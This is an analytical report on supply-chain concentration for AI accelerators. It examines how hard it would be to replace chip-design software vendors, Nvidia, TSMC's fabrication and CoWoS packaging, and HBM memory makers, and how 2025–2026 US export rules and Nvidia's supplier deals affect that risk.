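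A synthesis tool turns the engineers' circuit description, written in a specialised programming language, into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. A place-and-route tool gives every cell a position and draws the billions of wires between them. This takes two or three months and dozens of attempts. Sign-off tools then calculate whether signals will arrive on time and whether enough power reaches each part of the chip. Physical verification checks that the layout obeys the factory's rules and still matches the intended circuit.

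Alongside this work, engineers test the design by simulating it on ordinary computers and on emulators, special hardware that behaves like the unfinished chip. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that such testing takes 8 to 15 months, about 65% of design time. Companies test for this long because a mistake found after manufacture costs $50–100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months.

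The foundry supplies a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes its manufacturing process to the design tools. The kit contains electrical models of the transistors and the rules a layout must obey, such as the minimum gap between two wires. A 3-nanometre process has more than 25,000 rules. Foundries develop the kits jointly with the software vendors, starting about 24 months before production, and specify which tools customers must use for the final checks. Even an excellent rival tool is useless for a chip due soon at TSMC if TSMC hasn't confirmed that the tool's results match what its factory can make. ABI Research reports that TSMC expanded its certification work in September 2025 with Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, the three companies that already dominate the market.

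A team that switches vendors mid-project must redo the work from the step where the new tool comes in. If it replaces the synthesis tool, for example, it must also repeat place-and-route, sign-off and physical verification. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that this implementation work takes four to seven months for an advanced chip, which is a rough minimum for the delay if the change comes late. The team would also have to learn the new tools and rewrite the scripts that run them. Emulators are even harder to replace, because the test programs written for one maker's machines can run to millions of lines.

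When companies that use different design software vendors merge and choose to keep one, the other vendor's contract runs down over two to three years, because teams finish their current projects on the tools they started with. An emergency switch would presumably be faster, but teams would have to throw away work.

### Three vendors that can't replace one another

The three vendors hold over 85% of the market by revenue. Synopsys took in about $8 billion in 2025, Cadence $5.3 billion and Siemens's design-software business an estimated $2.2–2.5 billion. Kundojjala and colleagues' market shares by type of tool suggest that buyers do not always have two alternatives, even though there are three large vendors. The last column of the table below gives the HHI that those shares imply.

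| Type of tool | Leading product | Runner-up | Implied HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler, 84–85% | No figure | At least 7,000 |
| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime, over 90% | No figure | At least 8,100 |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre, over 85% | No figure | At least 7,200 |
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, 45–50% | Cadence Xcelium, 40–45% | About 4,100 |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium, 55–60% | Synopsys ZeBu, 35–40% | About 4,700 |

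Akimitsu's score of 2,030 for design software as a whole is therefore misleading, since timing sign-off alone scores about as high as advanced packaging.

Each vendor also leads in something different. Cadence's Virtuoso, a program for designing analog circuits, has no credible competitor, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. A chip team that needs PrimeTime, Calibre and Virtuoso therefore depends on all three companies. If each vendor had an independent 1% chance of a long outage in a given year, the team would have about a 3% chance of losing at least one of them, compared with a one-in-a-million chance of losing all three if they were interchangeable.

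Siemens would rank behind Synopsys and Cadence by revenue, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel all ask for layouts that pass the checks in its Calibre software. Synopsys and Cadence also sell physical verification software, so Calibre isn't strictly the only source. If Calibre became unavailable, the length of the production delay would depend mostly on how soon the foundries accepted another program's results, which their own policies partly determine.

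Large designers are probably better prepared than small ones to lose a software vendor. Synopsys said in 2023 that roughly two-thirds of 3-nanometre designs used its tools exclusively, while Cadence said that all of the top 20 chip companies used its digital design software. Both claims can be true because a large company runs many projects and can hold licences from both vendors. But few customers seriously test a replacement. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, a customer typically announces an evaluation, the current vendor offers 15–25% off, and the customer drops the evaluation before finishing it.

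Software can't be stockpiled the way chemicals can. Under the older perpetual licences, customers could stop paying for maintenance and keep using the version they had. Between about 2005 and 2015, the vendors moved most customers to time-based licences, under which customers lose access completely if they stop paying. The change improved the vendors' profits and shortened their customers' time to survive, which now depends on the expiry dates in private contracts.

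### The 2025 restriction on sales to China

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three vendors that they needed export licences to sell design software to China. The requirement covered Siemens even though it is a German company; its design-software business grew out of an American one, Mentor Graphics. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, during a trade truce in which China eased its controls on rare-earth exports.

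New sales stopped, and Synopsys also told its staff in China to halt services. Installed software generally kept working, because it runs on the customer's own computers and a licence key unlocks it until a set date. The interruption lasted five weeks, which was too short to test what happens when the keys start to expire, so it is good evidence that a brief interruption is survivable but weak evidence about the effects of a long one.

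Synopsys's revenue in China fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, excluding Ansys, the simulation company it had just bought. The five-week stoppage covered only about a tenth of the year, so it probably doesn't explain the fall alone. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute the fall to tightening export restrictions and to Chinese vendors winning business in older manufacturing processes. Synopsys's managers also acknowledge that companies they can't sell to usually turn to local suppliers.

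Cadence's Chinese business, by contrast, grew faster that year than the company had forecast, which suggests that Chinese customers were not abandoning American tools in general. The Chinese vendors' gains also seem to be concentrated in less advanced chips. As late as May 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues wrote that designers of every advanced chip in the world use software from the three established companies.

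### Whether AI agents loosen the hold

AI could weaken this dependence by writing new design tools or by making it cheaper to move between existing ones. So far, the established vendors have mostly used AI to sell more of their own software. Cadence's Cerebrus uses the company's other tools to run hundreds of automated attempts at a layout. Customers had used it on more than 1,000 finished designs by early 2025, up from 180 two years earlier. Synopsys says contracts renewed with AI features bring in about 20% more revenue. Such features can triple or quintuple the licensed software capacity a project uses.

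Agents, which work on their own for longer, may well increase that consumption. Cadence plans to charge for some of them as if they were extra engineers, and expects most of the revenue to come in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025, which doesn't suggest that the biggest chip designer expects to do without established tools soon. MarketsandMarkets' *AI EDA Market* estimates that the top five vendors hold 70–85% of the market for AI-assisted design software. That range is too wide to show whether this newer market is less concentrated than the old one.

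Kundojjala and colleagues doubt that a newcomer could replace a whole set of tools, and their main example is Mentor Graphics. Mentor was the largest vendor in the late 1980s, when it decided to rewrite all its software from scratch. The new version arrived years late, in 1992, slow and full of bugs, and Mentor never regained first place. This argument is largely about how long people take to write complicated code, and AI has weakened it. AI has done less about the other obstacle, which is that a foundry has to trust a new tool's results before anyone can use them to sign off a chip. An interview published by SEMI similarly describes existing tools as hard to replace, with more room for start-ups whose products complement them.

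The effort of switching vendors seems likelier to fall first. Translating scripts and test programs from one vendor's format to another's suits AI agents well because the work is tedious and engineers can check the results. If agents cut that work from months to weeks, a chip designer would recover faster even if the three vendors' market shares stayed the same.

### Licensed blocks and design partners

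Accelerator designers license processor cores, mostly from the British company Arm, for the general-purpose chips that sit beside accelerators. They also license the circuits that send data between chips at high speed and those that connect a processor to its HBM.

A licensed block is less interchangeable than its function suggests, because its supplier has to adapt it to each manufacturing process. Synopsys didn't have blocks ready for Intel's 18A process when customers began designing for it, and it lost early business to Cadence, so a second supplier was available in this case. But the two main suppliers of interface blocks are also the two largest tool vendors, so a designer that lost access to Synopsys could lose its timing sign-off and its memory interface at the same time. A planner who lists tools and blocks as separate nodes will miss this shared dependency.

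Arm has shown how a licence can become a chokepoint. In October 2024, during a lawsuit, it gave the phone-chip company Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel a licence much of Qualcomm's business relied on. Arm later withdrew the notice, and Qualcomm kept selling chips. A map of physical suppliers would not have shown the threat, because the dispute disrupted no factories.

Cloud companies that design their own accelerators usually depend on a design partner. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design* lists Broadcom as the partner for Google's and Meta's chips, and Marvell for Amazon's and Microsoft's. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese article on Nvidia's competitors, adds that OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. The Taiwanese company MediaTek has reportedly joined Google's programme. The Machine Behind AI gives Broadcom about 70% of this market and Marvell about 25%, but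 the site is anonymous and cites no source for either figure, so the figures deserve little weight. The list of partnerships is more useful because it shows that a problem at Broadcom would affect Google, Meta and OpenAI, which look like independent alternatives to Nvidia.

These partners often do more than design. Kundojjala and colleagues note that they hold software licences for their clients and manage several tape-outs at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the cost of Google's TPUs from the price Google pays supply partners such as Broadcom. If Google buys its chips through Broadcom, losing Broadcom could interrupt this year's deliveries as well as the next design. Some cloud companies are taking over more of the work. One large company, which Kundojjala and colleagues don't name, recently completed its first AI chip under an arrangement where the customer controls the tools.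 This makes the company less dependent on a design partner but directly dependent on the software vendor, in this case Cadence.

### Whether Nvidia is a single point of failure

Estimates of Nvidia's share differ widely. Huxiu gives it about 90% of the accelerator market, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. Most of the gap probably comes from chips that cloud companies make for themselves. Google's TPUs add to the world's computing power, but until recently Google didn't sell them, so a count of chip sales can leave them out. Both figures are also uncertain, because most companies don't disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI notes that all of its figures are estimates.

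The choice between them considerably changes the estimated risk. Suppose Nvidia stopped supplying chips, and its rivals needed six months to take over half of the manufacturing capacity it had been using. The world would lose 5.4 months of normal supply in the first year if Nvidia provides 60% of computing power, and 8.1 months if it provides 90%. The six months and the one-half are guesses, but rivals could probably take over much of the capacity because Nvidia owns no chip factories and TSMC's production lines would still be running. If TSMC stopped, Nvidia and most of its rivals would stop too.

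China is close to a real test case for whether other designers can replace Nvidia, because US export controls and Chinese policy have cut Nvidia's sales there. According to figures from the market-research firm IDC, relayed by AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Over the same period, shipments of accelerators other than GPUs, nearly all from Huawei and three other Chinese suppliers, rose by about 450,000. So these suppliers replaced some 85% of the missing Nvidia chips within a year. The share could be much lower by computing power, because this count treats a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip as equal. The title of an article by Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, suggests that replacement has been hardest in frontier training.

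CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, is one reason it would take longer to recover from the loss of Nvidia. It includes large libraries of routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own hardware. Most AI researchers now write their models in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which can also run on AMD's and Google's chips. But companies that train large models add their own low-level code to get the most out of each chip, and their engineers have to rewrite and retune it for different hardware. Existing data centres could keep running if Nvidia disappeared, because the software is already on their machines.

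Large AI companies have shown that they can do this work. Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from other suppliers, according to Huxiu, and Epoch AI lists it among the outside customers for Google's TPUs from 2026. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter.

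Other evidence suggests that Nvidia is hard to replace. Huxiu reports that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia products, and that Nvidia earns a margin of about 75%, roughly 20 points above its closest competitor. Customers wouldn't pay such high prices if they could buy enough of an equally good alternative. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training models to running them, where rivals had seemed to have a better chance.

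Some buyers depend on Nvidia much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all of them except Oracle have their own chip programmes. A smaller cloud company that has built its whole service around CUDA has no such fallback, so Nvidia is a single point of failure for it, at least for a year or so. Losing Nvidia would hurt Google, since it is an important supplier, but Google could fall back on its own chips. Nvidia would also count as a single point of failure for total world output if the planner can't tolerate losing several months' worth of chips, but it should still rank below TSMC.

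### What the November 2026 case means for buyers

In November 2026 some buyers in Southeast Asia lost access to Nvidia's servers although nothing had gone wrong in production. AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary.

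The halt followed a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US office that runs export controls. The US government had been investigating whether companies in the region were passing restricted chips to China, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed employee, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a Senate committee that he didn't believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he accepted at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

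*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a rule change on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to the four countries and to Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that Chinese-owned companies already needed licences wherever they were located. The change therefore mainly affects other buyers in the region. An American cloud company can now get chips for a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

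Buying from AMD instead wouldn't necessarily help the Malaysian company, because the rule applies to chips by their technical classification, whatever the brand, and so covers AMD's advanced accelerators too. *Nvidia Implications on Supply Chains* (Hampden, 2026) makes the similar point that a second supplier offers little protection if it uses the same distribution channels or manufacturing capacity. For buyers in these countries, US export policy is a shared dependency that a list of chip suppliers doesn't show.

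The rule also affects data centres that already have their chips. Operators that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned customers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which is small for an AI data centre, and operators must count chips at linked sites together. Depending on how an operator responds, a company that rents computing power from it could lose its supplier or find spare capacity there.

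New chip designers face another obstacle because foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule leaves designers without US approval fewer ways to show this, which could slow some of the competitors that might otherwise reduce the world's dependence on Nvidia.

Planners should also be careful with sales figures from the region. *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* (Chee, 2026) points out that most of the chips billed to Singapore were for customers elsewhere. A planner who used billing data to estimate the effect of the halt would overstate how many chips Singapore's data centres stood to lose and miss the buyers in other countries who had ordered through Singapore.

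## Assessing wafer fabrication, memory and packaging

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon can partly replace one another as chip designers, but their accelerators are made in many of the same factories. For fabrication, memory and packaging, a planner has to find out who else could do the work to the standard accelerators need, and how long they would take to start.

### What TSMC makes, and where

Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing processes in nanometres. The names no longer match any dimension of the transistor, so one company's 2-nanometre process may perform like another's 3-nanometre one. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per calculation.

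TSMC's newest process in production is 2 nanometres. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a dip in the company's gross margin to rising shipments of 2-nanometre chips. Accelerators tend to adopt new processes a little later. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, began shipping in volume in the same quarter and uses TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a reprint of a company announcement. A rival that wants to replace TSMC in today's accelerators therefore has to match its 3-nanometre process, which is easier than matching its 2-nanometre process.

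*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at over 78%. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, has reason to stress the island's importance, but the figure understates how much AI accelerators depend on Taiwan, because it includes older processes that many companies can run. TSMC has roughly 90% of advanced processor capacity.

| TSMC site | Process | Status in December 2026 |
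|---|---|---|
| Tainan | 5 and 3 nanometres | In production; another 3-nanometre factory due in the first half of 2028 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nanometres | In production since late 2025 |
| Arizona, first factory | 4 nanometres | In production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second factory | 3 nanometres | Built, with machines going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third factory | 2 nanometres and later | Under construction |

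The dates for the new Tainan factory and the second Arizona factory come from Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report and transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom* (2026) adds that TSMC is starting a fifth phase in Arizona and has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States.

The first Arizona factory can already make 4-nanometre processors for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. Rubin's 3-nanometre parts can't be made in Arizona until the second factory opens, so the American factories don't yet protect the supply of the newest accelerators against the loss of the Taiwanese ones.

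These schedules also roughly indicate how long it takes to replace a factory. TSMC bought its Arizona land in 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production there. Its additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan should start 14 to 20 months after it was announced. That is about as fast as a replacement could be, because TSMC already has the process, staff and suppliers nearby and may have begun preparing the site before the announcement.

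Taiwan's share of capacity will probably fall slowly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company would build 13 fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. About 70% of the new plants would therefore be in Taiwan.

### Why a design can't simply move to another foundry

If TSMC's 3-nanometre factories stopped, a designer who wanted Samsung or Intel to make the same processor could keep most of the circuit description but would have to change nearly everything after it. Engineers would have to repeat the four to seven months of physical layout with the new foundry's standard cells and rules, and they would need versions of all the licensed blocks that work on the new process. The new foundry would then have to make new masks, because masks drawn for one company's process can't be used on another's.

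The first wafers would take roughly another four months to become finished chips. Engineers would then test those chips for speed, power and reliability, and a serious mistake could add 6 to 12 months. Even if all went well and the new foundry had idle machines, a year to a year and a half looks like a realistic minimum.

Yield, the fraction of dies that work, is a further obstacle, and it weighs much more heavily on accelerators than on phone chips. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random on the wafer and that any one of them ruins a die:

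yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. The defect densities below are invented, but the die sizes are typical.

| Die | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 90% | 74% |
| Accelerator processor, 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |

The foundry with three times as many defects would still have a decent business in phone chips, but an accelerator designer would get a fifth as many good dies from each wafer. Designers build in spare cores and switch off faulty ones, so real yields are better than the formula suggests. Even so, a foundry's success with small chips is weak evidence that it could take over production of large ones.

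Samsung is the closest alternative to TSMC in experience. It has made chips at 3 nanometres since 2022, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips at a new factory in Taylor, Texas. Intel began volume production on its 18A process in Arizona in 2025, mainly for its own PC processors. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government money, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. Tesla's contract shows that a large customer will design an AI chip for a manufacturer other than TSMC if it has years to plan, but none of the three could take on Nvidia's orders at short notice.

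Another possible entrant is Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-factory project. Wei confirmed on the October call that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said that several forms of cooperation were possible as long as TSMC ran the factory, and that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. Using Terafab would add a site, making production less vulnerable to an earthquake, but the world would still depend on TSMC's process and management.

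### Hazards that Taiwan's plants share

Earthquakes, fuel shortages and a blockade could each affect several Taiwanese suppliers at once, but they differ in how far they reach and how long they last.

A strong earthquake damages wafers in process and knocks machines out of alignment, so factories have to stop, inspect and recalibrate. TSMC put its losses from the earthquakes of April 2024 and January 2025 at about NT$3 billion and NT$5.3 billion, each well under 1% of its current quarterly revenue of US$46.7 billion. Hsinchu and Tainan are more than 200 kilometres apart, so one earthquake is unlikely to hit both equally hard, and a planner should treat the hazard as only partly shared between them.

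All of them depend on imported energy. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, and natural gas, which arrives by ship, generates nearly half of its electricity. The government requires gas importers to keep only about 11 days of supply in reserve. TSMC could keep running for longer than that if gas shipments stopped, because coal stocks last longer and officials could ration power in favour of chip factories. Still, the gas reserve is small compared with the months of supply that chipmakers can often hold of a chemical.

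A blockade would stop fuel and materials from coming in and chips from going out. It might leave every factory undamaged, but engineers could not then estimate the recovery time, because it would depend on a political or military settlement. Planners can still estimate how the harm grows with the length of the blockade by running the same calculation for one month, six months and two years.

Many of the companies that could otherwise help TSMC's customers are exposed to the same hazards as TSMC. Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), which packages chips, King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), which tests them, and Unimicron and Kinsus, which make the substrates under them, are all Taiwanese and do much of their work on the island, so a planner assessing a blockade should count them together.

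### China's separate chain

China has built a second supply chain for accelerators because US export controls have cut it off from much of the existing one. Its largest foundry, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators on a process roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers with older equipment in several exposures. Each additional exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which raises costs and lowers yield.

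Early Ascend production made this chain look more independent than it was. In 2024 analysts found TSMC-made dies in a Huawei accelerator, and TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had ordered them. Huawei also relied on foreign HBM, including stacks that Chinese buyers had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. In September 2025 Huawei said it would use memory of its own design in accelerators from 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has also been developing HBM.

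Chinese suppliers' rising shipments in 2026 show that the chain works at some scale. But public figures don't separate chips made entirely in China from those that used up foreign stock, so it is hard to predict whether growth will continue once the stock is gone.

TSMC is a single point of failure if a planner requires even half of the world's normal supply of computing power, because SMIC is far too small to fill the gap and Chinese buyers want everything it makes. SMIC would be an adequate backup only if the planner just needed some AI chips to still be made somewhere.

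### Three memory makers that may amount to one

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially all the world's HBM outside China's new programmes. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 57% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. A quarter earlier, it put SK Hynix at 62% and Samsung at 17%. A ranking that relies on exact HBM shares can therefore be out of date within months. The third-quarter figures are already a year old, and in August 2026 Akimitsu still used a concentration index that matches them.

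Market shares are also of little use in assessing any particular accelerator, because its designer has to qualify each supplier's stack separately. Public announcements and press reports identify some pairings of accelerator and supplier.

| Accelerator | Memory generation | Suppliers identified publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | SK Hynix, alone at launch |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | SK Hynix and Micron |
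| AMD MI350 series | HBM3E | Samsung and Micron |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | HBM4 | All three have announced HBM4 for it; Nvidia doesn't publish their shares |

A chip can depend on a single memory supplier even when the market has three. When the H100 launched, neither Samsung nor Micron had an approved memory stack ready for it, so a long outage at SK Hynix that year would have stopped production of the leading AI accelerator.

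Qualification can take much longer than the two quarters planned for in 2023. Samsung announced its twelve-layer HBM3E in February 2024, but Korean newspapers did not report that it had passed Nvidia's tests until September 2025, about 18 months later. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the delay, since Samsung is the world's most experienced maker of ordinary memory.

Part of the reason is that a customer can ask for more than the industry standard. The HBM4 standard specifies 8 gigabits per second on each of 2,048 connections, or about 2 terabytes per second per stack. Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers for more than 10 gigabits per second per connection, or over 2.5 terabytes per second per stack. A supplier's stack could therefore meet the standard and still be too slow for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

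AMD could run short of memory for the MI350 if SK Hynix stopped production, even though AMD identified Samsung and Micron as the chip's memory suppliers. Nvidia would immediately try to buy more from those two companies, and whether AMD kept its supply would then depend on its contracts and on how much it could pay.

A planner has to estimate three different replacement times for HBM. If the accelerator's designer has already qualified a second supplier with stock or spare capacity, the switch could take weeks, but this is hardly possible in 2026 because all three makers have sold their output in advance. Qualifying an existing HBM maker takes roughly six to eighteen months. Building a new memory factory takes several years, and a new company would also have to learn how to stack the dies.

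New factories will eventually spread production across more regions. ITHome's *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026), a Chinese account of an Nvidia announcement, reports that Micron has committed more than $250 billion to memory manufacturing and research in Idaho, New York and Virginia. This gives buyers a source outside Asia, but only a fraction of the memory will be HBM, and Micron was already one of the three HBM suppliers.

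### What CoWoS does, and who else can do it

CoWoS uses an interposer because a processor exchanges data with HBM through thousands of connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can fit in so small a space. The accuracy of the machines matters more here than workers' mistakes. The machines have to line up tiny solder bumps across a large area and keep them aligned while the materials heat up and expand at different rates.

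A failed package wastes all the good chips inside it. For example, an accelerator might have two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If the packager attached each of the ten successfully 99.5% of the time, a hypothetical rate, about 95% of packages would work. At 98%, also hypothetical, only about 82% would. This waste is especially costly during a memory shortage, so designers have good reason to stay with the packager that has the best record.

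TSMC's share of packaging can come out above or below Akimitsu's 90%, depending on what the analyst counts:

- For CoWoS by name, TSMC's share is 100% or nearly so, since it is TSMC's own process, although TSMC has passed some steps to contractors.
- For the largest packages, it may also be 100%. Wei said in October that TSMC was producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and believed that no other company could.
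- For advanced packaging of every kind, including phone chips, TSMC's share is much lower, because Amkor, Taiwan's ASE, Intel and Samsung all have large businesses there.

The narrower definitions are better for a planner interested in accelerators. Even with those, a figure near 90% describes only current output. It would be more useful to know how much of TSMC's work other manufacturers could take over within a year, but no public estimate seems to exist.

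Package size is a technical barrier for rivals, who have to catch up with a product that keeps growing. A reticle field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, so a five-reticle package covers about 43 square centimetres, and a round 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly a dozen interposers that big. TSMC is also developing a 14-reticle version, of which only about three would fit. To control the cost, it is working on a method called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

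ASE, the largest packaging contractor, owns SPIL. Both SPIL and the American company Amkor can do interposer packaging similar to CoWoS, and they have handled parts of the process for chips that TSMC fabricated. They are the easiest substitutes because the package design could stay fairly similar. They still have to qualify each product, and their capacity for the complete process is much smaller than TSMC's.

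According to Noor and colleagues, Intel's main alternative, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges embedded in cavities in the substrate, each connecting two neighbouring chips, so the package doesn't need one large interposer under all the chips. The method costs less and avoids part of the size problem. But a designer can't move a finished CoWoS product to EMIB without redesigning the substrate and probably the layout of the bumps on the processor. EMIB is therefore more suitable for new accelerators than as an emergency replacement for CoWoS in existing ones.

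An analyst's question on TSMC's October call suggests that some customers plan to have chips from TSMC's factories packaged by a rival. The analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver a packaging solution. Wei avoided a direct answer, but said that getting customers' products to market was the company's first priority.

### Whether Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan

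As of December 2026, the answer for accelerators is very probably yes in most cases. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes wafers, but the large new packaging plants nearby aren't finished. Amkor broke ground in October 2025 on a two-phase packaging campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, and expected at the time to start production there in early 2028. TSMC also plans packaging plants in Arizona.

Wafers could in principle go to South Korea instead, where Amkor has a large operation and SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM. Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes how many wafers take each route, so a buyer can't tell from the label "made in Arizona" whether accelerators would keep arriving during a blockade of Taiwan.

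Arizona's fabrication capacity still has some value in the meantime. If an earthquake damaged Taiwan's wafer factories but spared its packaging plants, American wafers could keep those plants partly busy. In a blockade, the wafers would pile up until someone outside Taiwan could package them.

*Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in July to prepay Amkor for packaging and testing in Arizona. If Amkor keeps to its schedule, it should be possible to both make and package wafers in Arizona from 2028. Most of the memory would still come from Korea, and plants in Arizona would have to package much more than a few early products before they could protect world output.

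### A shortage with three suppliers

Nvidia expects to sell less in 2027 than its customers want. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the year, while customers' plans implied 100%. If revenue in the current year reaches the $411 billion analysts expected, 70% growth would bring it to about $700 billion and 100% to $822 billion, so Nvidia would leave roughly $120 billion, or 15% of demand, unmet.

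This is a serious shortage, but output would still rise by 70%. By comparison, if a packager that does 90% of the work stopped for six months and nobody could replace any of its output, the world would lose 45% of a normal year's accelerators, and deliveries would nearly cease during the stoppage.

Memory was the biggest constraint Nvidia cited. Nvidia buys from all three memory makers, but this hasn't prevented a shortage because all three are at full capacity. Packaging is much more concentrated, at TSMC, but wasn't the main complaint. Ranking steps by how scarce their output is would put memory first, while ranking suppliers by the effect of losing each one would put TSMC first.

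A shortage makes a failure harder to recover from because it uses up spare capacity. Jensen Huang told analysts that everybody in the supply chain was "running flat out". In a year with spare capacity, Samsung might make up part of a loss at SK Hynix within weeks, but in 2026 it could do so only by cutting or delaying deliveries to its own customers.

Stocks of finished goods also become more valuable in such a market, and they are unevenly spread. One of Nvidia's sales partners told Martin that Supermicro could ship certain server models in about two weeks, while Dell and others quoted 12 to 16 weeks, because Supermicro had risked building up inventory. Some buyers reported waits of up to a year. A buyer with access to existing stock could get through a short interruption that would stop a competitor's data centre project.

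### Whether Nvidia's deals add suppliers or reserve them

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced capacity deals with six suppliers. DoNews's *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026) lists the terms, and Nvidia's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026) helps show which relationships were already long-standing.

| Supplier | What expands, and where | Timing | New to Nvidia? |
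|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates, Japan; plant to reach three times its current capacity | New capacity from early 2028 | No |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates, South Korea | Existing lines at once; new and upgraded plants later | Yes, for substrates |
| Unimicron | Substrates, Taiwan | From the second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 | No |
| Amkor | Packaging, South Korea; interposer capacity up by more than 300% | End of 2028 | No |
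| KYEC | Testing, United States | April 2027 | No |
| SPIL | Optical engines, Taiwan; capacity up 15 times | Mid-2027, then doubling by the end of 2028 | No |

Optical engines turn electrical signals into light for the links between chips. They help Nvidia build bigger systems but don't provide another way to package a processor.

Of the six companies, only Samsung Electro-Mechanics was new to the part of Nvidia's supply chain it was joining, and it was already an established substrate maker. KYEC and SPIL had been testing and assembling Nvidia's chips for more than two decades. The deals therefore gave Nvidia one new supplier but did not increase the number of companies supplying the industry worldwide.

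However, counting companies doesn't show where the new capacity is. KYEC's American testing plant and Amkor's Korean expansion put capacity outside Taiwan, which would matter in a blockade. SPIL's and Unimicron's expansions are in Taiwan and add to the exposure there. A planner should therefore judge how much the deals help against each hazard separately.

Large percentage increases in capacity are also hard to interpret without a starting figure. Suppose Amkor's Korean plants do 3% of the world's accelerator packaging today, a figure chosen only for illustration. If their capacity quadrupled by the end of 2028 while the world's doubled, their share would rise to 6%. That would be a valuable reserve for a few priority customers, but TSMC would remain a single point of failure for anyone who needed most of normal output.

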